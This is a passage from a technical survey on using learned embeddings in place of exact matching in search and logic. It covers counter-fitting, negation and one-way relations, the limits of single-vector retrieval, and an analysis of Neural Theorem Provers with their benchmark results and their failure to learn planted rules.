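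Mrkšić and colleagues also looked at 17 pairs that the Paragram vectors had badly misjudged. Counter-fitting fixed eight, and five of those were in neither list, so the corrections spread to other words. But "groom" and "bride", which differ in the same way as fatherOf and motherOf, stayed too close. A later method, in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), also accounts for how moving a pair affects its relation to other words.

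The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. Because they already existed, counter-fitting required almost no labour from its users, but part of the improvement came from the kind of hand-made knowledge that learned similarity was supposed to replace.

### Negation

A sentence and its negation have opposite meanings but may differ by only one word. *NevIR* (2023), by Orion Weller, Dawn Lawrie and Benjamin Van Durme, tested whether search models can distinguish them. Each test used two documents that differed only in a negation, with one query for each document. A model passed if it ranked the right document first for both queries, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Most models did no better than that, and those that compress each text into a single vector were among the worst.

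Coen van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) and added a second test with queries that exclude something. Only models that read the query and the document together did reasonably well on both tests, and even the best of them did worse than people. Further training on one test did not reliably improve results on the other.

Matching "is safe" with "is not safe" is a nuisance in a search engine, since a page about which drugs are not safe in pregnancy is still on the right topic. It is much worse in a prover, which can then prove the opposite of what its knowledge base contains.

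### One-way relations

A fatherOf fact should match a parentOf query, but not the reverse. Symmetric tables can't represent this difference, and neither can distance or cosine similarity between embeddings. Both measures are symmetric, so any threshold accepts both directions or neither, however the embeddings are trained. Researchers have therefore tried other ways of comparing embeddings.

Order embeddings, which Ivan Vendrov and colleagues proposed in 2016, compare two vectors entry by entry. One term entails another if each of its entries is at least as large as the other's matching entry. With father = (2, 1), mother = (1, 2) and parent = (1, 1), father and mother each entail parent, and neither entailment holds in reverse. A program can measure how badly an entailment fails by summing the squared shortfalls, and train the vectors to reduce this sum for known entailments. But order embeddings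 can't record that no one is both a father and a mother, because for any two points there is a point that entails both, in this case (2, 2).

Box embeddings do better on this. Luke Vilnis and colleagues (2018) represent a term as a box, a range of values in each dimension. The score for getting from a to b is the share of a's box that lies inside b's. In one dimension, let parent be the range from 0 to 1, father the lower half and mother the upper half:

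| Fact | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| fatherOf | parentOf | 1 |
| parentOf | fatherOf | 0.5 |
| fatherOf | motherOf | 0 |

Any threshold above 0.5 treats all three correctly. If grandfatherOf and grandpaOf also shared a box, and childOf had its own, boxes would get all four pairs of predicates right, but they would still not swap the arguments of parentOf and childOf.

Hyperbolic embeddings, which Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela introduced in 2017, place terms inside a ball in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. This leaves room for a tree with many branches, with general terms near the centre and specific ones further out. The distance between two points u and v is

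$$d(u, v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u \rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v \rVert^2)}\right)$$

This distance is also symmetric, because swapping u and v doesn't change it. To get a direction, Nickel and Kiela also compare the two terms' distances from the centre.

Link predictors can also represent one-way rules. Rocktäschel describes a method that scores a possible fact by multiplying the predicate's vector with a vector for the pair of individuals, which has no negative entries. If every entry of the parentOf vector is at least as large as the same entry of the fatherOf vector, parentOf scores at least as high as fatherOf for every pair. Constraining the two predicate vectors is therefore enough to enforce the rule throughout the knowledge base.

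Embeddings can therefore represent entailment geometrically, but the difficulty is finding out which entailments hold. All of these methods learn entailments from a source such as WordNet's hierarchy or a list of rules, and a program that has the rule "parentOf(X, Y) if fatherOf(X, Y)" can apply it without an embedding. The embedding adds something only if it also gets the direction of entailment right for pairs missing from the source.

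### When the cosine is arbitrary

A different problem concerns the numbers themselves. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that for some models, cosine similarity depends on choices that have no effect on what the model predicts. They work at Netflix, and their models recommend items by multiplying a vector for the user with a vector for the item. If we multiply one entry of every item vector by 10 and divide the same entry of every user vector by 10, all the predictions stay the same. The cosines between items do not. Here is a small example with one user and two films:

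| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Predicted scores | Cosine of the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5 and 1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 2) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 5 and 1 | 0.98 |
| (3, 0.2) | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | 5 and 1 | −0.98 |

The films are unrelated, nearly identical or nearly opposite, depending on the row, and no viewing data could show which row is right.

Whether this happens depends on the training objective. Most objectives penalize large values to keep the model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, every row of the table is equally good, and Steck and colleagues prove that one permitted scaling can make the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of meaning.

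We can do the same with ComplEx's scoring formula. If we multiply the first entry of every predicate's vector by 4 and halve the first entry of every constant's vector, all the scores stay the same but the cosines between predicates change. A penalty on the size of each vector normally fixes the scale, so the similarity of two predicates depends partly on that penalty.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is measuring cosines between vectors trained for another purpose. Modern text encoders normalise vectors to length 1 during training and learn from the cosine directly. Bouhsine's reply seems right, and Steck and colleagues themselves suggest training on cosine similarity as a remedy. For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine rank all pairs in the same order of closeness, since the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos. A prover should therefore train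 its embeddings with the same comparison it will use in proofs, as Rocktäschel and Riedel do.

### How many sets of matches fit

Even well-trained vectors may have too few dimensions to represent every combination of matches. Suppose we place Abe, Homer and Bart on a line in that order. If we put a question on the same line, its two nearest names can't be Abe and Bart, because Homer is always closer than one of them. In a plane, we can put the names at the corners of a triangle, and then any two of them can be the nearest to a question.

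Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Take n documents and suppose that for every set of k documents, some query ranks exactly those k at the top. All vectors have length 1, and the lowest score in the set must beat the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

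The proof compares volumes. The queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries do not overlap. All these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them.

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, this requires at least 12 dimensions if k is 2, 425 if k is 100, and 3,296 if k is 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, so a prover that needs only a few synonyms for each name is far from this limit. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the requirement for small sets is modest in practice as well as in theory. It proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to get nearly the largest margin that any number of dimensions would allow.

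Weller and colleagues also built a test, LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, such as quokkas, and has two correct answers. These answers all come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover almost every possible pair of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that appear in the top 2 and top 100 results.

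| Model | How it represents a text | Top 2 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Counts of exact words | 85.7 | 93.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per word or part of a word | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever | One vector | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embed | One vector | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embed | One vector | 0.8 | 4.8 |

An old formula for exact word matching far outperformed the best embedding models on very simple questions. The number of dimensions can't be the reason, because five are enough in principle to represent all of LIMIT's answers if the numbers are precise enough, as S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*. Weller and colleagues accept in the revised version of their work that their bound requires a margin.

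In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how well the document vectors could support search by computing a vector for each query directly from the right answers. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, which included LIMIT, these ideal query vectors found at least 95 percent of the right documents, while real encoders rarely found more than half. So good query vectors exist, but the encoders fail to learn how to produce them. After training on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the right documents for new queries in its top 2 results, even though it had seen all of those documents during training. A model with one vector per word or part of a word found 99.8 percent.

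Models of that kind compare each part of the query with its best match in the document and add up the results, which is much closer to matching term by term. Wikum and colleagues suggest that this partly explains their success. These models may also have a deeper advantage. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) construct patterns of relevance that require exponentially large single vectors but can be represented by sets of vectors of moderate size.

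LIMIT suggests that a prover should avoid putting too much information into one vector. Embedding a single name avoids most of the problem, but embedding a whole fact does not, because the vector then has to keep the predicate and each argument distinguishable.

### Coverage at almost no labour

The strongest argument for embeddings is that they can score any two terms, including pairs that nobody thought to compare. Mrkšić and colleagues worked with 76,427 words, which make about 2.9 billion pairs. With an encoder that reads text, a new name needs only one new vector. Even grandpaOf, which appears in no facts, gets a useful vector from its spelling and from what the encoder learned about the word "grandpa".

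Weller and colleagues tested how much embeddings help when names differ. For the 46 people who are correct answers in LIMIT, they replaced the things each person likes with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25, which matches exact words, had done far better than the embedding models before the change. Afterward its score fell by more than 89 percent, and it did worse than most of them. The score of Qwen3's embeddings fell by 38.9 percent.

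Mrkšić and colleagues used word vectors to repair exact matching in a program that tracks what a user wants in a conversation about restaurants. The program recognised only the exact words in its list, so "pricey" did not count as "expensive". They added every word within a certain distance of a listed word as an alternative, and chose the distance by trying several on practice conversations. The program's score rose from 68.6 to 72.5 with ordinary GloVe vectors, and to 73.4 after counter-fitting. For conversations about tourist information, the corresponding scores were 60.5, 60.9 and 62.8.

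For the counter-fitted versions, they specified that the possible values of each property exclude one another, which moved "Chinese" and "Indian" apart as kinds of food. The two words are related in most texts, but a person who asks for one kind of restaurant does not want the other. Adapting similarity to a purpose this way takes little extra work, since the program's designers already had the list of values.

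Further training of a whole encoder can adapt it more thoroughly, but can also make it worse at other searches. When S and colleagues trained single-vector models on data like LIMIT, the share of correct answers found in the top 10 rose from about 1 to about 40 percent. (Weller and colleagues, who trained on different attributes from those in the test, got only 2.8 percent.) But on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches, the share found in the top 100 fell by more than 40 percent. Models with several vectors per text lost only about 1 percent.

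## Neural theorem provers: replacing equality with distance

An encoder trained on searches positions names to help with searching, but a prover needs two names to be close when one can replace the other in a proof. The most direct way to get such embeddings is to learn them from proofs, as Rocktäschel and Riedel's Neural Theorem Prover (NTP) does. It looks for proofs in the same way as Prolog, but scores every comparison of two symbols by the distance between their embeddings. This score changes gradually as the embeddings move, so training can adjust them to make true facts easier to prove and false ones harder.

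### Unification by distance

The NTP binds variables exactly as Prolog does. But if an item h in the head of a rule and the item g opposite it in the question are both symbols, one new case replaces the old cases c and d:

```
c.  h and g are symbols     score = min(score, k(h, g)), go on
```

The function k turns a distance into a similarity:

$$k(h, g) = \exp\left(\frac{-\lVert \theta_h - \theta_g \rVert}{2\mu^2}\right)$$

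Here θ_h and θ_g are the embeddings of the two symbols, the double bars stand for the distance between them, and μ is a constant. Rocktäschel and Riedel set μ to 1/√2, which makes the denominator 1, so the similarity is e to the power of minus the distance. Identical symbols are at distance 0 and score 1. Distances of 0.1, 1 and 3 give scores of 0.90, 0.37 and 0.05.

No distance gives a score of exactly 0, so two symbols never fail to match. Any predicate matches any other with the same number of arguments, and any constant matches any other constant. A branch of the search fails only if two atoms have different numbers of arguments, if the proof exceeds a preset depth, or if the proof would apply the same rule twice, which the program forbids to prevent loops.

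This is soft unification, or weak unification with similarities computed from learned embeddings. (*Learning Invariants through Soft Unification* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2019) uses the term differently, for a network that learns which symbols should act as variables.) These similarities are automatically transitive under the product. The distance from a to c is at most the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c, so k(a, c) is at least k(a, b) × k(b, c). But the NTP combines scores with the minimum, under which the similarities are generally not transitive.

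Rocktäschel chose the minimum because every match in a proof has to succeed. Multiplying the scores would express the same requirement, but would probably have made training unstable for longer proofs. When a query has several proofs, the NTP takes the highest score:

$$\text{score}(\text{query}) = \max_{\text{proofs}} \; \min_{\text{matches } (a,\, b)} \; e^{-\lVert \theta_a - \theta_b \rVert}$$

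### The grandpaOf question again

Suppose that training has produced these distances, which are invented for the example:

| Pair | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| grandpaOf, grandfatherOf | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| fatherOf, parentOf | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| abe, homer | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| homer, bart | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| grandpaOf, fatherOf | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| abe, bart | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| grandpaOf, parentOf | 1.2 | 0.30 |

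The question grandpaOf(Q, bart) now has six proofs. Two match it directly with a fact, and the other four use the rule in line 3 and then a fact for each of its conditions.

| Lines used | Worst match | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 1 and 2 | grandpaOf, grandfatherOf | abe | 0.90 |
| 3, then 1 and 1 | bart, homer | abe | 0.45 |
| 3, then 2 and 2 | bart, homer | homer | 0.45 |
| 1 | grandpaOf, fatherOf | abe | 0.41 |
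| 3, then 2 and 1 | bart, abe | homer | 0.37 |
| 2 | grandpaOf, parentOf | homer | 0.30 |

The NTP answers abe with a score of 0.90, where Prolog failed after three comparisons. As with a hand-made table, the score is the similarity of the one pair of names that did not match exactly. But the search also finds that Homer is Bart's grandpa, with a score of 0.45, by treating a parent as a father and Bart as Homer. If the question had used the name grandfatherOf, Prolog would have found only the first of the six proofs.

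Because almost no match fails, the number of proofs grows quickly. With 1,000 facts, a rule with two conditions has a million proofs, since each condition can match any fact. Rocktäschel and Riedel kept only the best few matches for the first condition before moving to the second. This usually finds the best proof but can miss it. *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2018) went further and compared each goal only with the facts nearest to it.

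### Training on hidden facts

The embeddings start as random numbers, and the NTP trains them by trying to prove facts already in the knowledge base. Each fact would match itself perfectly, so training would not improve the embeddings. To prevent this, the program sets the score of that match to 0 while it tries to prove the fact. Any proof then has to come from other facts and rules.

Training also needs false statements, because without them the program could put all the symbols at a single point and every proof would score 1. The program makes these statements from real facts, much as ComplEx does, by replacing the first individual, the second or both. It rejects any that are already in the knowledge base, but some of the rest may be true facts that nobody entered. Each batch has 10 real facts and 40 made-up ones.

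If s is the score of a statement, its loss is −log s for a real fact and −log(1 − s) for a made-up one. Since s equals e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance in the worst match of the best proof, the losses become

$$L_{\text{real}} = d \qquad\qquad L_{\text{made-up}} = -\log(1 - e^{-d})$$

Training on a real fact therefore moves the two symbols in that match closer together, and training on a made-up fact moves them apart, with a stronger push when they are closer. The minimum and the maximum drop all the other matches, so each statement changes only two vectors.

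Suppose someone adds the fact grandpaOf(abe, bart) to the family. Early in training, grandpaOf might be at a distance of 1.0 from grandfatherOf, with the other distances as in the table. When the program hides the new fact, the proof through line 3 scores 0.37. Matching the fact directly with line 1, fatherOf(abe, homer), scores 0.41, because grandpaOf happened to start closer to fatherOf. So training pulls grandpaOf towards the wrong predicate, fatherOf.

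Training on false statements can correct this. If the program makes up grandpaOf(abe, homer), the best proof uses the fact grandpaOf(abe, bart), and its weakest match is between Homer and Bart, so training pushes their vectors apart. The direct match with line 1 also depended on treating Bart as Homer. Once their similarity falls below 0.37, the proof through line 3 scores highest, and training on the hidden fact starts to move grandpaOf towards grandfatherOf. Whether this happens depends on where the vectors start and which false statements the program draws.

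### Rules with unknown predicates

In the family example, someone wrote line 3 by hand. The NTP can also learn rules, if the user supplies a template that gives a rule's shape and leaves its predicates open:

```
#1(X, Y)  if  #2(X, Z) and #3(Z, Y)
```

Each numbered predicate gets its own vector, which starts at a random point. Every predicate matches every other to some degree, so the program can use the unfinished rule in proofs from the start. Training moves the rule's vectors along with all the others. A template can also require the same predicate in both conditions by repeating its number, as in "#1(X, Y) if #2(X, Z) and #2(Z, Y)". The user decides how many copies of each template to train.

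To read a rule after training, the program replaces each unknown predicate with the nearest known one. If #1 has ended up at a distance of 0.2 from grandfatherOf, #2 at 0.1 from fatherOf and #3 at 0.3 from parentOf, the rule reads exactly like line 3. The similarities are 0.82, 0.90 and 0.74, and the program reports the lowest, 0.74, as its confidence in the rule. In general, for a rule with unknown predicates i and known predicates p,

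$$\text{confidence} = \min_i \, \max_p \, e^{-\lVert \theta_i - \theta_p \rVert}$$

Rocktäschel and Riedel point out that a rule's confidence is an upper limit on the score of any proof that uses the rule. But it measures how close the learned vectors are to actual names, not how often the rule is true.

### Results on four knowledge bases

Training on proofs alone is slow, because the first scores are mostly noise and only the best proof of each statement changes any vectors. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore trained a second version, NTPλ, jointly with the link predictor ComplEx. The two share one set of vectors, and training minimises the sum of their losses. ComplEx quickly moves the vectors of symbols that appear in similar facts closer together, which gives the prover a better starting point. At test time, only the prover makes predictions.

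The hardest reasoning test was a knowledge base called Countries, with 244 countries, 23 subregions such as Western Europe, and 5 regions such as Europe. It has only two predicates, locatedIn and neighborOf. For each of 20 test countries, the program has to work out which of the five regions it is in. There are three versions of the task, and each removes more facts than the last:

- **S1** removes the regions of the test countries. Their subregions remain, so a program can go from country to subregion to region.
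- **S2** also removes their subregions, so a program has to guess from a neighbouring country. This can go wrong, since neighbours are sometimes in different regions.
- **S3** also removes the regions of those neighbours, so a program may have to go on to a neighbour's neighbour.

The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking of the candidates scores 100, and a random one scores about 20. The figures after the ± show the variation between runs. The NTPλ scores come from *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017), which compared NTPλ with several other methods.

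| Task | ComplEx | NTP | NTPλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 99.4 ± 0.4 | 90.8 ± 15.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| S2 | 88.0 ± 2.8 | 87.4 ± 11.7 | 93.0 ± 0.4 |
| S3 | 48.4 ± 6.3 | 56.7 ± 17.6 | 77.3 ± 17.0 |

NTPλ did best on all three tasks, and its lead over ComplEx was largest on S3, which needs the longest chain of steps. ComplEx scores each possible fact separately, so it has no direct way to follow such a chain. But both provers' results on S3 varied a great deal between runs.

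The other three knowledge bases were Kinship (family terms of the Alyawarra people of Australia), Nations (relations between 14 countries) and UMLS (relations between medical concepts). For these, the program ranked each test fact against false versions of it. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true fact, so ranks of 1 and 4 give an MRR of 0.625.

| Knowledge base | Measure | ComplEx | NTP | NTPλ |
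|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | MRR | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| | Ranked first | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | In top three | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Nations | MRR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | Ranked first | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| | In top three | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| UMLS | MRR | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | Ranked first | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| | In top three | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The plain NTP beat ComplEx only on Countries S3 and Nations, and its only advantage on Nations was that it ranked true facts in the top three two percentage points more often. Rocktäschel and Riedel's main claim, that their model outperforms ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases, is about NTPλ. The three presumably include Nations, where NTPλ ranked more true facts in the top three than ComplEx did but fewer in first place. NTPλ clearly beat ComplEx on Countries and UMLS, but needed ComplEx as a training aid on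 both.

Other methods soon did better. On S3, Das and colleagues reached 95.1 with MINERVA, a program that learns to walk through a knowledge base from one fact to the next. It uses embeddings to help choose which link to follow, but the links are exact. Das and colleagues also reran several models on Kinship and UMLS, with a slightly different ranking. DistMult, a simpler link predictor than ComplEx, had a higher MRR than NTPλ on both Kinship (0.88 to 0.79) and UMLS (0.94 to 0.91), but scored only 15.8 on S3.

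A user can read the rules that NTPλ learned, which is a real advantage over a link predictor. For Countries, it found the rules that the tasks call for:

```
0.90   locatedIn(X, Y)  if  locatedIn(X, Z) and locatedIn(Z, Y)
0.63   locatedIn(X, Y)  if  neighborOf(X, Z) and locatedIn(Z, Y)
0.32   locatedIn(X, Y)  if  neighborOf(X, Z) and neighborOf(Z, W)
                             and locatedIn(W, Y)
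```

On the UMLS knowledge base, NTPλ learned that "is a" is transitive, with a confidence of 0.77, and that "interacts with" is transitive, with a confidence of 0.88. The first rule is correct, but the second is doubtful, because drug A may interact with drug B, and B with drug C, without A interacting with C. The second rule may still have helped to predict facts in UMLS.

None of these tests measures whether the prover can match predicates with different names but the same meaning, as in the grandpaOf example. The two predicates in Countries are not synonyms, and S3 is hard because of the number of steps, not mismatched names. In the other three, the program has to restore missing facts in one shared vocabulary. A direct test would rename some predicates in the questions and count how many of the lost proofs the prover recovers. The published results are good evidence that the NTP can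 learn to chain facts together, but only indirect evidence that it repairs exact matching.

### Planted rules

A program can also predict facts correctly without having learned the right rules, and this is hard to detect in real data because nobody has a list of the rules it should find. De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, therefore generated data from rules they had chosen. In their main experiments, each of five predicates was true of each individual with probability 0.5, or of each pair with probability 0.25. They then added one rule by making its conclusion true wherever its conditions held.

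They gave the plain NTP three copies of a template with the right shape and trained it 50 times. Recall is the share of planted rules it recovered. A rule counts as recovered if at least one copy decodes to the right predicates. They also hid some facts that followed from the planted rule and tested whether the NTP could predict them. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a true fact scores higher than a false one, so guessing gets 0.5.

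| Conditions in the rule | Arguments per predicate | Recall | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

When the rule had two or three conditions, the NTP almost never found it, yet it still predicted facts fairly well, so anyone who looked only at the predictions would have concluded that it was learning. More data did not help, since recall for two-condition rules was still 0.02 with 800 individuals. Giving the NTP more attempts, with 50 copies of the template, raised recall only to 0.06, and a much larger share of the rules it proposed were wrong.

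### How a direct match crowds out the rule

The cause is easiest to see with one condition. In de Jong and Sha's example, the planted rule is "hasSibling(X) if hasBrother(X)", and the template is "B(X) if A(X)". The knowledge base contains hasBrother(emily), and the program has to prove the hidden fact hasSibling(emily). It has two good candidates:

```
Direct match:       hasSibling with hasBrother
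Through the rule:   hasSibling with B, and A with hasBrother
```

Suppose the direct match starts with a score of 0.45, and the two matches in the proof through the rule start at 0.60 and 0.37. That proof scores 0.37, so the direct match is the best proof, and training pulls hasSibling and hasBrother closer together. The direct match's score rises to, say, 0.50. The vectors for A and B have not moved, so the direct match wins by more the next time. It can keep winning for the rest of training, in which case the program never learns the rule.

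The direct match is also more likely to have the higher score at the start. The proof through the rule scores only as high as the worse of its two matches, so if all three scores are equally likely to fall in any order, the direct match scores higher two times in three. A rule with two conditions needs three good matches and competes with two direct matches, because the conclusion can match either condition.

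Two findings support this explanation. After training, the scores of the rule and the direct match had a correlation of −0.85, so when one was high the other was usually low. The starting positions also mattered. When de Jong and Sha took the copy that had started closest to the planted rule and halved its distance from the rule before training, recall rose from 0.42 to 1.0 for rules with one condition, and from 0 to 0.90 for rules with two. The NTP could therefore represent and keep the rules, but it usually failed to reach them from a random start.

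A direct match can also explain why the predictions looked so good. Take the rule "isFather(X) if isMale(X) and hasChild(X)", and suppose that training has only moved isFather close to hasChild. The program then gives a high score to every father and every mother. In the planted data with one argument per predicate, a third of the individuals for whom the conclusion is false still satisfy any given condition. A program that checked only that condition would rank a true fact above a false one two thirds of the time and tie otherwise. If each tie counts as half, its ROC-AUC would be 0.83, and the NTP's was 0.81. With two arguments, the same calculation gives 0.90, and the NTP's was 0.89. So the NTP predicted about as well as a program that matched the conclusion with one condition and ignored the other.

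When a rule has only one condition, making its two predicates similar loses the rule's direction. Everyone with a brother has a sibling, but someone with a sibling may have only sisters. Once hasSibling and hasBrother are close, the program can infer either from the other with the same score. The test could not reveal this error because it included only queries about the rule's conclusion. Training includes false hasBrother statements about people who have siblings, which push the two predicates apart, but the NTP still failed to find the rule in about half the runs.

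Similarity can thus make a rule that should be one-way apply in both directions. Rocktäschel measured the same effect in a matrix factorisation model that learned from text and contained no prover. For pairs of people that the text described as parent and child, the model gave "father" an average score of 0.89, so it treated nearly every parent as a father. After Rocktäschel built in the rule that fathers are parents, that score fell to 0.00, while the score of "parent" for known fathers rose from 0.72 to 0.96. One of the rules that NTPλ learned on Nations also seems to point the wrong way. Under this rule, which has a confidence of 0.46, a country that behaves negatively towards another expels that country's diplomats. Expelling diplomats is a kind of negative behaviour, but most negative behaviour is less severe.

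### Updating more than one proof

If the rule loses because only the best proof gets an update, updating other proofs as well might fix this. De Jong and Sha changed the loss to sum over several proofs of the same statement. They tried using the two highest-scoring proofs, the best proof of each kind (such as the best direct match and the best proof through a rule), and a combination of both methods. The table gives the recall for predicates with one argument.

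| Conditions in the rule | Best proof only | Top two | Best of each kind | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

For two conditions, the combination raised recall from 0.04 to 0.92 and ROC-AUC from 0.81 to 0.96. It was much less successful with three conditions, although using the top three proofs instead of the top two raised recall to 0.64. The combination works because training now updates the rule's vectors even while the direct match scores higher. False statements keep lowering the direct match's score, and the rule's score can eventually exceed it.

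These tests were still easy, because the template always had the right shape and there was usually only one rule to find. Recall fell to 0.47 when de Jong and Sha planted two rules with two conditions each, and to 0.34 when the conclusion followed from the conditions only 70 percent of the time. They also didn't test NTPλ. Its training with ComplEx might help by giving all the vectors better starting positions, but it might also make the problem worse, since it moves predicates with many facts in common, such as hasSibling and hasBrother, closer together.

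The same kind of failure still concerns researchers who combine learning with logic. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes it as a "reasoning shortcut", in which learned predicates fit the training labels but misrepresent the concepts they are supposed to stand for. The idea behind soft unification also continues to attract interest. *Tensor Logic* (2025) proposes a programming language in which objects "borrow" conclusions from each other in proportion to the similarity of their embeddings. *SoftReason* (2026) computes a predicate's embedding from its definition.

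Other rule learners avoid the competition by giving up direct matches. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) gives each place in a rule a set of weights over the known predicates, and training gradually concentrates the weights on the predicates that fit the data. The program looks up every condition in the stored facts, so it can't prove hasSibling(emily) by treating a hasBrother fact as if it were a hasSibling fact. It has to learn a one-way rule from hasBrother to hasSibling. A user can then extract the rule and run it in an ordinary symbolic solver, usually with some loss of accuracy. The drawback is that grandpaOf no longer matches grandfatherOf just because their vectors are close. To connect them, the program has to learn a rule, which requires facts that use both names.

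## What a soft proof score means

The Neural Theorem Prover (NTP) used a distance to compute a score of 0.90 for Abe as Bart's grandpa. The case for learned similarity assumed that closeness can replace equality in a proof. But provers rely on properties of equality that are easy to overlook. For example, a conclusion holds equally whether someone stored it as a fact or left the program to derive it. Maene and De Raedt worked out which of these properties a soft prover should keep, and found that the NTP lacks most of them.

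### Four requirements

In plain words, they are as follows:

- Two programs that lead to the same conclusions should give every question the same score.
- A proof should not gain from a detour, in which it matches a with c and c with b instead of matching a with b.
- A term should be able to lie between two others, as grey lies between white and black.
- Training should be able to adjust every proof of a question, including proofs that do not yet score well.

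Let s(x, y) be the similarity of symbols x and y, P(π) the score of a proof π, and P(q) the score of a question q.

| Requirement | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | If two programs have the same logical consequences, P(q) is the same in both, for every q and every s |
| No gain from detours | If π′ replaces the match of x with z in π by matches of x with y and y with z, then P(π′) ≤ P(π) |
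| Terms in between | For any x ≠ z, there can be a y with s(x, y) > s(x, z) and s(y, z) > s(x, z) |
| Signal for every proof | s is differentiable, and P(q) can have a gradient with respect to every proof of q |

A gradient measures how much the score changes when a vector moves slightly. Where it is zero, training leaves the vector alone.

### Two equivalent programs with different scores

Maene and De Raedt's counterexample to equivalence needs only three constants:

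```
Program A:   p(a)        p(b)        p(c)
             eq(X, X)  if  p(X)

Program B:   p(a)        p(b)        p(c)
             eq(a, a)    eq(b, b)    eq(c, c)
```

In ordinary logic, each program entails the same six facts. Suppose s(a, b) = 0.1 and s(a, c) = s(b, c) = 0.5, and we query the NTP for eq(a, b).

In program A, the only head that fits is eq(X, X). The prover sets X = a and then has to match a with b, which scores 0.1. The condition p(a) matches a fact exactly, so the final score is 0.1. Program B offers three facts to match:

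| Fact | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| eq(a, a) | a with a, b with a | min(1, 0.1) = 0.1 |
| eq(b, b) | a with b, b with b | min(0.1, 1) = 0.1 |
| eq(c, c) | a with c, b with c | min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 |

The NTP uses the best proof's score, so the same question now scores 0.5. Replacing a rule with a list of its consequences is harmless in Prolog, but here it gives a doubtful statement five times the score.

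These similarities are somewhat extreme. Under the NTP's formula, if two of them are 0.5, the third must be at least 0.25. But with a third similarity of 0.25, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.5, which still breaks the requirement.

If the similarities were min-transitive, s(a, b) would have to be at least 0.5 and the two programs would agree. Maene and De Raedt warn that this repair fails once rules can contain "not". Fuzzy logic usually scores "not q" as 1 minus the score of q. The rule "r if q and not q" can never apply in exact logic, so deleting it changes no conclusion. But under this scoring, if q scores 0.5, the rule gives r a score of min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5.

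### White, grey and black

Another drawback of min-transitivity is that no term can lie between two others. Grey, for example, lies between white and black, so we would like white and grey to score 0.5, grey and black to score 0.5, and white and black to score less, say 0.25. But min-transitivity requires s(x, z) to be at least as large as the smaller of s(x, y) and s(y, z), so white and black must score at least 0.5. The same argument rules out any y that is more similar to both x and z than they are to each other.

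Someone could keep the 0.25 and give up min-transitivity, as the NTP in effect does, but then detours pay. Here is a program with one fact and one innocuous rule:

```
colour(car, black)
shade(X, grey)  if  colour(X, grey)
```

The question colour(car, white) matches the fact with a score of 0.25. For shade(car, white), the program matches white with grey in the rule's head, then grey with black in the fact, and takes the minimum of the two scores, which is 0.5. It therefore gives a higher score to the claim that the car's shade is white than to the claim that its colour is white.

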